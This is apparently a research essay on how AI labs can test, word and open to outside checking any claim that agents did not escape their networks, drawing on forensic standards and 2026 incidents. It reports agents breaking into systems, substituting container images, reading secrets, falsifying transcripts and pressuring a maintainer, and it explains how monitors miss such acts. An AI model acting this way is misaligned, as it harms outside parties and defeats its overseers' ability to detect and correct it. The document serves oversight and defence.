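In another case, hiding the reasoning would have made the monitor miss the internal research model's break-in. The monitor caught it only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. None of the commands or results set off an alarm by themselves. A lab would therefore do better to review each transcript both with and without the reasoning, and to investigate an alarm from either review.

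It may also help to ask the reviewer a narrower question. Anthropic took the results of the commands Mythos 5 had run, showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the same model, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% to be real. During the incident itself, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic couldn't check all of its AI graders' work by hand and advises caution about individual rates, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large. To check a claim about leaving the network, the reviewer only needs to recognise an outside system. It doesn't need to decide whether the agent meant any harm, which is the judgement the monitor got wrong.

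Claude recognised the Mythos 5 incident in the search of 481 million transcripts, but Anthropic already knew about it. If another agent had reasoned its way to the same mistake, its reasoning might have misled the reviewer too. Anthropic says it is crucial to red-team monitors against this, which means having testers deliberately try to get bad behaviour past them. Published exercises of this kind have found gaps in monitoring systems.

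### Actions that transcripts don't record

Even a perfect reviewer can't find an action that isn't in the transcript. Two of the 100 messages that METR and Redwood traced came from periods that a container reset had wiped from the record. The same agent wrote both and later reasoned about seeing messages of its own that it didn't remember sending.

Another message appeared on the board about three and a half hours after its author's transcript ended, because the agent had started a background program that posted messages automatically. Wijk and colleagues found the command that started the program, but not the later message. A background program could connect to a machine outside the network in the same way, and the transcript might not record the connection.

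Agents can also falsify parts of their transcripts, as some of OpenAI's did in July. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that labs should treat transcripts as untrusted input and protect the systems that record and display them as security-critical. He notes that current AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from people, and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence. Transcript searches are therefore more useful now than they may be with later models.

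A transcript is also a poor guide to what happened on somebody else's machine, because it records only what that machine sent back. Anthropic first reported that its internal research model had broken into several neighbouring systems, then corrected this a day later to say that the model had tried several but got into only one. The model had also installed a remote-control script on that system. The transcript can show the installation, but not whether the script was still running a month later.

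Outside records can fill some of these gaps. Hakan (2026), in the journalist's newsletter *Edition 14*, describes how a volunteer identified the package that Claude had uploaded, which Anthropic hadn't named in July. Anthropic had already disclosed the incident, so the volunteer didn't discover it independently, but identifying the package gave outsiders something to check Anthropic's account against.

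### Comparing transcripts with network records

Network records make a good second source because they tend to fail in different ways:

| Question | Transcripts | Network records |
|---|---|---|
| Did anything connect to an outside machine? | Usually, if an agent's own command made the connection | Yes, at every exit the lab monitors |
| Which run was responsible? | Yes | Often unclear, if runs share an address or an internal service |
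| What did the agent send? | Often, in readable form | Seldom, if the traffic was encrypted |
| Why did the agent do it? | Only the reasons it wrote down | No |
| Did a program inside the network keep connecting after the run? | No | Yes, at monitored exits |
| What happened on the outside machine? | Only what the machine sent back | No |

Network records would have been a quicker check than transcripts for the four incidents at Irregular. The test environments weren't supposed to have internet access, so a single successful connection to an outside address would have revealed the misconfiguration, regardless of what Claude thought about it. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

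The agents at AISI were allowed to use the internet, so investigators could learn little from the fact that an agent had connected, and would need the transcripts to tell what it was using the connection for.

A lab can also use network records to measure how complete its transcripts are, much as METR and Redwood used the message board. It would randomly sample outgoing connections from its test environments and try to trace each one to a run. If Anthropic and Irregular had done this in July, and the network records went back to January, they might have found connections that didn't match any run in the search, which would have suggested that some transcripts were missing.

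The lab needs accurate times to match the two kinds of record. The transcripts that OpenAI supplied gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate those from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in a reply from a website. The typical error in their tests was 12 seconds, but one estimate was about nine hours off, and they expected more large errors where such moments were rare. On a busy network, even a 12-second error can be enough to confuse one agent's connection with another's, so the lab should record the exact time of every command as the agent runs it.

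## How do forensic examiners word a finding of no compromise?

A forensic examiner who searches a lab's records and finds no sign that an agent sent data out can report the result in three ways:

- "We found no evidence that the agent sent data out."
- "The evidence indicates that the agent did not send data out."
- "The agent did not send data out."

Companies that have had a security incident often say they found "no evidence" of compromise. This describes only the result of a search, though readers can easily take it for a denial. "The evidence indicates" expresses a judgement about what probably happened, while "did not" claims a certainty that a search of records can seldom justify.

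### What the examiner must have done

An examiner can truthfully write "we found no evidence" after a careful search, a careless one or a search of the wrong server. To make the sentence useful, the examiner has to add which records they searched, what period the search covered, how they searched, and which records were missing.

Before writing "the evidence indicates", the examiner must also consider why the search might have found nothing. *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, by the digital forensics researcher Eoghan Casey (2025), gives three explanations for a lack of findings: there was nothing to find, the traces were lost by accident, or somebody removed them. The examiner has to judge how likely the search would be to find nothing under each explanation.

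Biedermann and Vuille (2016), in *Digital evidence, ‘absence’ of data and ambiguous patterns of reasoning*, show what goes wrong when nobody does this. Swiss prosecutors suspected a man of throwing a hand grenade at his estranged wife. Police found no signals from his mobile devices at the scene at the time of the attack, and a court correctly remarked that this did not necessarily mean he wasn't there. But the court would presumably have counted a signal against him, so on its reasoning neither result could help him. The illustrative figures include a 99% chance that he would have had his devices with him at the scene and a 90% chance that police would then have detected them. On these figures, the lack of a signal is about ten times as probable if he was not the attacker as if he was. The ratio falls towards one if an attacker who planned ahead would have left his phone at home.

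A lab is tempted to make the opposite mistake and write that "the logs are consistent with the agent having stayed inside." That statement would be just as true if the logs were empty, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. Biedermann and Vuille recommend deciding before the search what each possible result would mean, so that nobody can fit the explanation to the result afterwards.

To state flatly that an event didn't happen, an examiner must exclude every way it could have happened. This is occasionally possible, for example if a network had no outgoing link, or if the total outgoing traffic was too small to contain the weights. Otherwise the examiner is presenting an inference as a fact. Casey gives an example adapted from *Development of evaluative opinions* (2021), guidance by the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales. A report states that "there were no communications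 between Mr X and Mr Z", but the examiner knows only that their own procedures didn't find any.

Casey also advises against "seems to be" and "could be". They admit uncertainty without giving the reader any idea how much there is.

### Casey's certainty scale

Casey had proposed a scale for grading digital evidence more than twenty years earlier. Casey (2002), in *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence*, argued that courts were accepting computer records without asking how reliable they were. His scale depends mainly on how hard it would have been to tamper with the evidence and whether independent sources agree:

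| Level | State of the evidence | Casey's wording in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Contradicts known facts | Erroneous or incorrect |
| C1 | Highly questionable, for example because of signs of tampering | Highly uncertain |
| C2 | One source, with no protection against tampering | Somewhat uncertain |
| C3 | Harder to tamper with, but too little for a firm conclusion, or with unexplained inconsistencies | Possible |
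| C4 | Protected against tampering, or several independent sources that agree | Probable |
| C5 | Several independent, protected sources that agree, with small uncertainties | Almost certain |
| C6 | Tamper-proof and unquestionable | Certain |

In 2002 Casey thought that no digital evidence could reach C6. He also warned that the levels apply to data, not conclusions, because people can draw a wrong conclusion from reliable data.

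In 2020 he proposed a way of using the scale in evaluative opinions, which compare how well the evidence fits competing explanations. In the version he taught in 2025, the examiner grades the evidence separately under each hypothesis. For example, the same firewall log might fit "the agent made no direct connection" very well and "the agent connected directly" very badly. C4 now also requires several independent sources that are hard to tamper with, whereas one protected source used to be enough.

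Suppose an agent ran in a sandbox from 09:00 to 15:00 with access to an internal package service but no permission to use the internet. The lab wants to know whether the agent connected directly to an outside machine. The examiner tests the hypothesis that it didn't:

1. The transcript contains no command that would have made a connection. The agent could have falsified the transcript, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July, so this is C2.
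2. A firewall that the agent could not control has no record of an outside connection. That agrees with the transcript, but one of the two sources is weak, so a cautious examiner would stay at C3.
3. Sensors on the machine hosting the sandbox, which different staff administer, agree with the firewall. The evidence is now C5 if both sets of records are well protected and the only remaining doubts are small ones, such as a difference between clocks.
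4. The examiner then discovers that the firewall's records are missing from 11:10 to 11:30. Until somebody explains the gap, the evidence drops to C3. If it turns out that someone deleted the records, it drops to C1.

If an overloaded log server caused the gap, the examiner could keep C5 for the rest of the run and report the gap separately. A fair finding would be: "Firewall and host records agree that the agent made no direct outside connection from 09:00 to 11:10 or from 11:30 to 15:00 (C5). For the other 20 minutes we have only the host records and the transcript."

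Neither sentence covers what the agent sent through the package service. The agent could have leaked an access key by that route even if the records are rated C5, which is why Casey's warning about conclusions matters here.

### Errors in the search itself

Examiners' tools and procedures can also introduce errors. *Establishing Confidence in Digital and Multimedia Evidence Forensic Results*, guidance from the US Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), advises examiners to identify how their tools and procedures could fail and what they have done about it. It advises against relying on a single error rate, because software errors are often systematic. Forensic Focus' *Barbara Guttman And Jim Lyle On Confidence In Digital Forensic Results* explains that random errors come from the underlying algorithm, while systematic errors come from its implementation. For example, a tool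 that can't read a certain type of log will miss every entry of that type, however well it does on average.

Casey's 2002 paper describes a university network where the system that collected flow records lost none in the 15 minutes starting at 05:00. In the 15 minutes starting at 18:30 that day, it kept 206,760 records and lost 179,520, or 46%. A device meant to limit other traffic had also been restricting the delivery of the records. An average loss rate would have hidden the problem, because the losses were concentrated in the busiest hours. An examiner who found no record of a brief connection at 18:30 would have had little reason to conclude that none had occurred.

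The investigators could measure this loss only because the flow records had sequence numbers. An examiner who claims that nothing happened should report such losses alongside the result.

Guttman, Butler and colleagues (2022) reviewed the scientific foundations of digital investigation for NIST. They concluded that its methods rest on sound computer science, but that examiners may not find all the evidence. Their review therefore supports conclusions based on evidence that examiners find much more than conclusions based on their finding none.

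### Putting a likelihood ratio into words

In 2015 the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published a guideline based on likelihood ratios, which examiners usually express in words. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), the institute had worked this way since 2010, and ENFSI wanted nearly sixty laboratories to do the same.

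The guideline includes an example of a verbal scale. Since a clean search with sensitivity s has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − s), it is possible to work out how good a search has to be before an examiner can use each phrase:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for "no escape" over "escape" | Sensitivity required |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Weak | 50% to 90% |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | 90% to 99% |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | 99% to 99.9% |
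| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | 99.9% to 99.99% |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong | 99.99% to 99.9999% |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong | Over 99.9999% |

By these standards, a search that would find nine escapes out of ten gives support on the border between "weak" and "moderate", and "strong support" requires a search that misses at most one escape in a thousand. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts might not even qualify as "weak", because its likelihood ratio for a fifth incident could be as low as 1.9.

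If the sensitivity is uncertain, the examiner can state a range. The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* gives "between 10 to 100 times more support" as acceptable wording, which for a clean search would correspond to a sensitivity of 90–99%.

Examiners following the guideline don't give the probability of the event itself, because that also depends on everything else the court knows. A likelihood ratio of 10 means the clean search is ten times as probable if there was no escape as it is if there was one. Reading it as odds of ten to one against an escape is a mistake statisticians call transposing the conditional. ISO 21043, an international standard for forensic science, has separate parts on interpretation and reporting, which also helps to keep a finding separate from a conclusion about what happened.

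US intelligence analysts, by contrast, have to say how likely an event is. Their standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, defines "unlikely" as 20–45%, "very unlikely" as 5–20%, and "almost no chance" as 1–5%. Analysts are also instructed not to put the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the judgement in the same sentence, since readers can confuse the two.

These terms are easier for the public to understand, but a lab whose prior probability of an escape was 4% could write that there was "almost no chance" of one before anyone had opened a log. A lab that uses this scale should also publish the likelihood ratio, so that readers can see how much of the confidence came from the evidence.

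### The dispute over numbers

Horsman (2019), in *A Digital Evidence Certainty Descriptors (DECDs) for digital forensics*, argued that examiners cannot justify such figures and should use a standard set of terms instead of trying to quantify uncertainty. He wrote that examiners lack statistics from past cases on which of two actions is more likely to have produced a given trace, and that a figure based on personal judgement would be arbitrary and might mislead a court. His scale has six terms, including "conceivable" and "conclusive fact".

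Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2020), in *Digital evidence exceptionalism?*, replied that probability measures a person's uncertainty about a particular event, so it doesn't require a record of similar events. An examiner with no figures can still judge whether a finding is more probable under one explanation than another. If even that is impossible, they argue, nobody can say what the finding is worth, and it should not be used as evidence at trial. They also object that Horsman's terms express how sure an examiner is of an explanation, when the court should judge the explanations. They accept that investigators may rank explanations this way while still working out what happened.

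Casey's paper offers some support for Horsman's worry. To show how easily an examiner can produce a misleading number, Casey used data from 350 computers to calculate, with 95% confidence, that a computer's clock would be within about 13 hours of the true time. He had left out five other computers because they didn't fit the pattern, and four of those had clocks more than six years slow. He called the result "highly suspect".

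Avoiding numbers doesn't make examiners more cautious. Sunde and Franqueira (2023) cite an earlier study by Sunde in which digital forensic practitioners tended to state their conclusions in categorical terms. They proposed building opinions from explicit arguments instead. Biedermann and Kotsoglou later criticised this method in *More on digital evidence exceptionalism*.

A group advising the UK's Forensic Science Regulator has agreed that examiners with a reliable dataset should give a number, those with some data that isn't statistically robust should give an order of magnitude, and those relying only on experience should use words (minutes of the *Interpretation Specialist Group (SG) Meeting*, 2025).

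An AI lab is in a better position than most examiners because it can test its own monitoring and collect the data that Horsman says is missing. It may therefore be able to justify a number for ordinary, careless leaks. But it will probably have few or no realistic cases of an agent trying to hide, so for those it could often defend no more than an order of magnitude.

### Three statements from 2026

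On 9 July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents began replacing a trusted container image in the package service with one it controlled. A container image is the set of files a system uses to start a container, so any system that used the substitute would have run the agent's code. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked but "found no evidence that another workload pulled or executed the substituted image".

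OpenAI words this carefully, stating as fact what it could confirm and describing the rest as the result of a search. But the passage doesn't describe the records that OpenAI checked. If it relied only on the package service's log, the evidence is weak, because agents again obtained administrator access to that service on 13 July. If records from the machines that run containers agree, the evidence could be C4 or better. OpenAI may also have a good argument from missing traces. The agent was trying to get its target to run the image, which would have let it complete its task, so a success would probably have been visible in its transcript. With those details, OpenAI might have been able to write "the evidence indicates".

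METR (2026) used two different wordings in one post. It said it "currently" had no evidence of agents hacking third parties, presenting this as the provisional result of a search. But it wrote of two intrusions by outside attackers that "we believe no sensitive information was accessed", which is a judgement about what happened.

METR gave reasons for that judgement. In one of the intrusions, attackers probed a public service that mistakenly exposed some unpublished data. To get the sensitive part, they would have had to discover a bug, exploit it, then find and download the right transcripts, all without causing a single error message. METR thought this highly unlikely. Readers can assess the argument because it identifies a trace that a successful theft should have left. It still depends on the errors having been logged, and METR says it has since increased its logging.

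The other intrusion shows how much a monitor can miss. An attacker used a stolen METR key for three weeks and consumed model credits worth about $600,000. METR's own tests often caused heavy usage and strange error messages, so the theft didn't stand out.

Irregular, the firm whose misconfigured tests let AI models attack real websites, made the weakest of the three statements. It wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had "no evidence of a customer's systems being breached or customer's data being leaked", but its audit was still going on. It also acknowledged that such incidents had occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, someone who read 1,000 random transcripts would have less than a 10% chance of seeing one. Irregular also acknowledged that monitoring tools flag most of the attacks that models are supposed to make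 in these tests.

The word "customer" also matters because Irregular's customers are AI labs, while the main victim was the owner of a website whose name matched a fictional target. Models had extracted credentials there and got into a production database. Irregular says so in the same post, but anyone who saw only the sentence about customers could conclude that no outsider had lost data. OpenAI was clearer on this point in an update on 4 August, writing that Irregular "has not identified impact beyond the affected site's own data" and that the audit was ongoing.

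### LastPass in 2022

The password manager company LastPass shows how a "no evidence" statement can be true and still leave customers badly misinformed. On 25 August 2022, LastPass announced that an intruder had entered its development environment and taken source code and technical information. It said it had seen no evidence of access to customer data or to the encrypted vaults that hold customers' passwords. On 15 September, it said it had completed its investigation with the security firm Mandiant. It reported that the intruder had been active for four days in August and that there was no evidence of activity outside that period.

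On 30 November LastPass disclosed that someone had used information from the August intrusion to get into its cloud storage and view some customer data. On 22 December it added that the intruder had copied a backup of customers' vaults. The passwords in the vaults were encrypted, but the website addresses were not.

LastPass published the full timeline in early 2023. The second operation began on 12 August, when the first ended, and continued until 26 October. The intruder was therefore active in September, when LastPass reported that it had no evidence of such activity.

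The statement failed for reasons that also apply to AI labs. The intruder had stolen a senior engineer's credentials, so LastPass at first had difficulty telling the intruder's actions from legitimate work. Its search was therefore poor at detecting the kind of access that someone with the stolen information would seek. The denial about customer data also covered only "this incident", and LastPass later treated the theft of the vaults as a second incident. An examiner could have avoided much of the harm by adding that the intruder had taken technical information that might help in another attack, and that the search could not reliably detect the use of valid credentials.

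### Leaving out what the company knows

"No evidence" describes a search poorly, but it is honest if the company has found nothing. On 22 October 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, announced settlements with four companies that it said had known more than they disclosed. All four had been victims of the hackers who compromised SolarWinds, a maker of network management software.

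According to the SEC, the technology company Unisys described the risk of a cyberattack as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which hackers had taken gigabytes of data. Avaya, a communications company, said hackers had accessed a limited number of emails but did not mention that they had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage. The security company Check Point described intrusions only in generic terms. Mimecast, which provides email security, did not disclose what kind of source code the hackers had taken or how many encrypted credentials they had accessed. Unisys paid $4 million and the others about $1 million each, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

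The Avaya case is the closest parallel to a claim about an AI agent. Avaya's statement about the emails could be accurate and still mislead, because a reader would assume that the company had listed everything important it had found. If a lab writes that it has no evidence that weights left its network, readers will also assume that it found no evidence that access keys did.

Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented, arguing that the SEC was punishing victims of a crime for omitting details that investors didn't need. Uyeda became acting chairman in January 2025, and that November the SEC dropped its remaining case against SolarWinds itself. The law against misleading investors didn't change, but the 2024 orders are now a less reliable guide to which omissions the SEC will pursue.

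### When the company has to show that data is safe

Under the US health privacy rule, the law presumes a breach if someone acquires, accesses, uses or discloses unprotected health information in a way the rule doesn't permit. The organisation has to notify the people affected unless it can demonstrate a "low probability" that the information was compromised, or one of a few narrow exceptions applies. Finding no evidence of harm isn't enough. The organisation's assessment has to consider at least what the information was, who obtained it, whether they actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

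Before 2013, organisations had to notify people only if they judged the risk of harm to be significant. Under the current rule, missing records make it harder for an organisation to show a low probability of compromise and so avoid notification. Microsoft would have had this problem with its expired logs if it had held health data under such a rule and known that an intruder had accessed it.

The presumption applies only once the organisation knows of access that the rule doesn't permit. In August 2022 LastPass knew about stolen source code but not about any access to customer data, so a similar rule might not have changed its first announcement. Such a rule also wouldn't help if nobody had noticed an agent's activity.

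A presumption of compromise, like the one for health data, would make a large difference after a known intrusion. On 19 July 2026 OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets. Under such a presumption, OpenAI would have to treat each one as compromised until it could show otherwise. Replacing a key could reduce the risk, but OpenAI would still need evidence about whether anyone had used the old key before the replacement.

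## How can a lab test its claim and let others check it?

A lab that wants to say more than "we found no evidence" has to show that it would probably have noticed an escape. It can partly measure how likely it was to notice one by staging harmless escapes. It can then set out its whole argument so that others can look for weak points, and give some of them the access they need to do so.

### Seeded tests

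In a seeded test, defenders plant a harmless event and see whether their monitoring detects it. To test a claim about agents leaving the network, they could send marked data, such as random text with a serial number, to their own outside machine by each route they know about. The staff who handle alerts shouldn't know when the tests will happen. The defenders then check which items arrived, since an item blocked by a firewall isn't a miss, and count how many of those the staff noticed.

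For a fair test, the lab should count a success only when somebody has identified the transfer as unauthorised. An alarm alone isn't enough, as the port sweep at OpenAI showed. The lab should also give an outsider a digest of the test plan beforehand, so that it can't quietly drop the tests that went badly.

Suppose the staff notice 18 of 20 items. The measured sensitivity is 90%, but with so few tests the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. At 90% sensitivity, a search that finds nothing is 10 times as probable if the agent did not escape as if it did. Across the confidence interval, that ratio ranges from about 3 to 80, which covers both "weak" and "moderate" support on the European forensic scale.

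More tests narrow the range, but a lab needs many of them to justify a strong claim. If the staff notice every item, 29 tests are enough to show with 95% confidence that the sensitivity is at least 90%. Showing 99% takes 299 tests, and showing 99.9%, where "strong" support begins, takes about 3,000.

The total can also hide poor detection on one route. Suppose the defenders sent five items by each of four routes, and both misses were among the five sent through an internal package service. The sensitivity for that route is 60%, with an interval from 15% to 95%, so the lab knows almost nothing about how well it detects items on the route that OpenAI's agents used. The lab should publish the result for each route, or at least for the worst one.

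A lab can't run seeded tests for a period that has already passed, such as last May. It can add artificial entries to a copy of the old logs and see whether its search finds them, but this tests only the search. To test the recording, it needs real events from that period that it knows about from another source. For example, if purchase records show that machines downloaded 200 software updates in May and the network log contains 188 of them, the log covered about 94% of that kind of traffic.

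Past incidents are also useful test material because they come from what agents did rather than what defenders imagined. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported running its newer safeguards on the incidents at Irregular. The classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and those that block dangerous autonomous actions in products like Claude Code would have blocked two. The results are encouraging, but with only three incidents, they are compatible with true block rates as low as 29% for the first set of classifiers and 9% for the second.

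### Routes that nobody thought of

Seeded tests cover only the routes that the defenders have thought of. If OpenAI had run them in early May, it might well have tested direct connections from the sandbox but not the package service, so even a perfect score would not have covered that route.

Outside testers can extend the list. METR summarises two three-week exercises from 2026 in which people tried to defeat a lab's internal monitoring of its agents. A METR employee tested some of Anthropic's systems and found "several novel vulnerabilities". Another, working with someone from Redwood Research, found "a number of" vulnerabilities at OpenAI. They also learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, which seeded tests on monitored runs would not have revealed.

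Two teams working separately can estimate how many routes both have missed, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the lab's team lists 12 routes and an outside team lists 8, with 6 on both lists. The outside team has found half of the lab's routes. If it has also found half of all routes, there are 16 in total. The teams have found 14 between them, so two are missing from both lists. This estimate is probably too low, because a route that is hard for one team to find will usually be hard for the other. Still, a small overlap would be a clear warning that the combined list is far from complete.

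### Setting out the argument

A good score in seeded tests supports only part of the claim. The lab also has to show that the monitoring ran throughout the period and that nobody changed its records afterwards. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation set out such arguments in assurance cases, which are called safety cases when the claim is about safety. Assurance cases start with a top claim, divide it into sub-claims that would together establish it, and give evidence for each. Many also list reasons for doubt, called defeaters.

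In the 2010s John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed eliminative argumentation, a method organised around doubts about a claim. It holds that people should become more confident as they rule out ways the claim could be false, not just as they collect evidence that fits it. A doubt may concern the claim itself (an agent could have opened an exit that nobody listed), the evidence (somebody could have edited the traffic records), or the step between them (the records could be accurate and still not distinguish a copy of the weights from ordinary replies to customers).

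A lab can list doubts about its argument without conceding it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case with a table of such doubts, called defeaters. Some are still open, and the paper says that an unresolved one "points to where further evidence or argumentation is needed". How much a doubt weakens an argument depends on what the argument relies on. Many of the defeaters in that table would defeat an argument that the AI isn't capable of causing harm, but they matter less in this case because it relies mainly on controls.

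A lab should likewise argue that too little data left its network for its weights to have been copied out. This argument holds however clever the agents are, as long as they couldn't interfere with the measurement. If the lab instead argues that its agents aren't clever enough to get out, one unexpected success would prove it wrong.

### A sketch for model weights

Suppose a lab wants to claim that no usable copy of a certain model's weights left its network between 1 March and 31 May. The model takes up a terabyte, and the smallest copy worth having takes up 250 gigabytes. The top claim is true if these four sub-claims are:

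| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt | What could remove the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths: the lab has listed every exit | Records of network changes, a physical inspection, a search by outside testers | An agent with administrator access opened a new exit | A change record that agents can't edit, compared with the list daily |
| Coverage: traffic records exist for every listed exit on all 92 days | Numbered records with none missing | Recording failed at one exit for 20 minutes | The speed of that connection, which limits how much could have left |
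| Log integrity: nobody altered the records | Daily digests that an outsider holds | Somebody altered records before the lab computed that day's digest | The cloud company's own count of outgoing data |
| Sensitivity: the search would have found 250 gigabytes leaving, whole or in parts | Seeded transfers of random data of that size, some of them split up | A copy left among replies to customers | Checks that the replies came from the model |

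The 20-minute gap shows why a lab has to work out the consequences of each doubt. A connection of 1 gigabit per second can carry at most 150 gigabytes in 20 minutes, which is too little for a usable copy unless another 100 gigabytes are unaccounted for elsewhere. At 10 gigabits per second, 1.5 terabytes could have left, so the argument fails until the lab finds another record of those 20 minutes.

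An unlisted exit would undermine the claim most, because the other three sub-claims cover only listed exits and could all be true while the weights left by another route. This was a realistic worry at OpenAI, where agents set up public load balancers on 19 July. A lab in that position can't make the claim for any period after the agents gained administrator access unless it has a record of network changes from a system the agents didn't control.

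A lab that serves the model to the public sends out enough text that a copy of the weights could be hidden in it. Without some check on that traffic, the lab could not resolve the last doubt in the table.

### How confident can the lab be in the whole argument?

An argument that needs every one of its parts is weaker than any of them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried two ways of combining the parts. If dᵢ is the doubt about part i, meaning the probability that it is wrong, the "product" method gives a confidence of

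(1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ)

and the "sum of doubts" method gives

1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

The lab can calculate its confidence in the top claim by multiplying its confidence in each sub-claim, which is correct if the sub-claims fail independently. Alternatively, it can add up the chances that each sub-claim is false and subtract the total from 100%, which gives a lower limit however the failures are related. With 95% confidence in each of the four sub-claims about weights, the first method gives 81% and the second gives 80%. To be 95% confident in the top claim, the lab would need nearly 99% confidence in each sub-claim.

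Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of an argument that an AI system wouldn't help people carry out cyberattacks. The fragment had seven parts, and each needed 99.3% confidence for the whole fragment to reach 95%. They thought this would be very hard to achieve, and that a complete argument would be harder still. Frontier AI also has no standard for how much checking by developers is enough, whereas aircraft software does.

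They suggest that a claim supported by several different arguments might be stronger. Our lab could add a second argument, that no account the agents could use had read enough of the weight files to make a copy. Either argument is enough alone, so if the lab is 80% confident in each, its confidence in the claim rises to 96%, provided the arguments don't share a weakness, such as one administrator account that could alter both sets of records.

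These percentages are mostly judgements. Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts to make the estimates more reproducible, but still found it difficult to put numbers on confidence. I expect this to be a particular problem if a lab uses its own model to judge whether that model has escaped. Estimating the percentages is still worthwhile because it shows which doubts matter most. Barrett and colleagues also recommend bringing in outsiders whose job is to find flaws in the argument, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

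### Records that other people hold

An agent that can alter a lab's records usually can't alter another company's, and neither can the lab. Cloud companies generally charge for outgoing data by the gigabyte, so a lab that rents its machines can compare its own traffic totals with the bill. If they agree, the lab can support its argument about weights with a second measurement, made by a company that has a commercial reason to count every gigabyte. A 100-byte key is too small to show up on the bill.

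The owners of outside services have more detailed records, but the lab has to tell them what to look for. If Anthropic had only asked the first two organisations it reached whether they had seen anything unusual, both would have said no. It is better to ask owners to search their records from the dates in question for the network addresses the agents could have used and the names of accounts the agents created.

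People sometimes notice an agent's activity without being asked to look for it. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 was pressuring the maintainer of an open-source project, who gave it a warning. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the model's reply: "I don't think your warning is fair". The other party to an exchange like that has a record of it, whatever happens to the transcript.

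A lab could make such witnesses more useful by sending all its agents' traffic from a fixed set of addresses and publishing them, as operators of some web crawlers already do. A website owner who saw strange edits could then look up where they came from and whom to tell. The volunteers who followed the trail from the German wiki in September had to guess the source from names and writing style. Published addresses wouldn't identify an agent that connected through somebody else's service, as OpenAI's agents did when they used a program on Hugging Face to reach Google.

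A negative answer is stronger evidence if the witness kept full records and searched them thoroughly. Many service owners keep their logs for only a few weeks, so the lab should ask early.

### Who gets to investigate?

Outside witnesses see only what reached them, so checking the lab's whole argument requires someone independent with access inside the lab. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026), METR called for such access in July 2026, after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

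The investigation that METR and Redwood actually carried out at OpenAI was much smaller. Three people worked there for six days. The agreement that METR later signed with Anthropic, about the four incidents at Irregular, is more generous:

| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two days at first, then two further visits of two days | Eight weeks at first, extendable by mutual agreement |
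| Period | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | Investigators spoke with nine researchers in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
| Findings | Published 26 August | Apparently none published by early December |

Wijk and colleagues' investigation at OpenAI covered seven agreed questions, all about the agents' behaviour and reasoning or the test that triggered them. They couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They could ask for data from OpenAI's infrastructure but couldn't retrieve it themselves. Apart from a description of the scope and terms, OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. For example, it limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version of the report had more than a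 hundred.

The agreement left out what matters most for a claim about leaving the network. It excluded the extent of the security compromise and whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. The investigators also had no mandate to confirm OpenAI's statement that agents first gained administrator access to the package service on 26 June. Their report is therefore good evidence about how the agents behaved, but OpenAI couldn't cite it to show that nothing else left its network.

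In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credited OpenAI for inviting outsiders but objected that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". They also pointed out that the fuller data came late. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator, wrote that the team's understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" on the last visit, when it had a much more complete set of transcripts.

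Wijk and colleagues were more positive. They thought the extra visits and fuller data had greatly strengthened their report, and called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations.

I think both sides are right about the facts, and the late data supports the critics' view of the terms. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the investigators would have unknowingly published a less accurate account. They could correct it because OpenAI chose to let them. The US National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash. Ajeya Cotra, another of the three investigators, has said that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in outsiders voluntarily.

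The investigators also disclosed that they worried a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but readers should consider this when deciding how much weight to give anything the report doesn't criticise.

### More access, but more redaction

Anthropic went further in October 2026, when *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team was starting to get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

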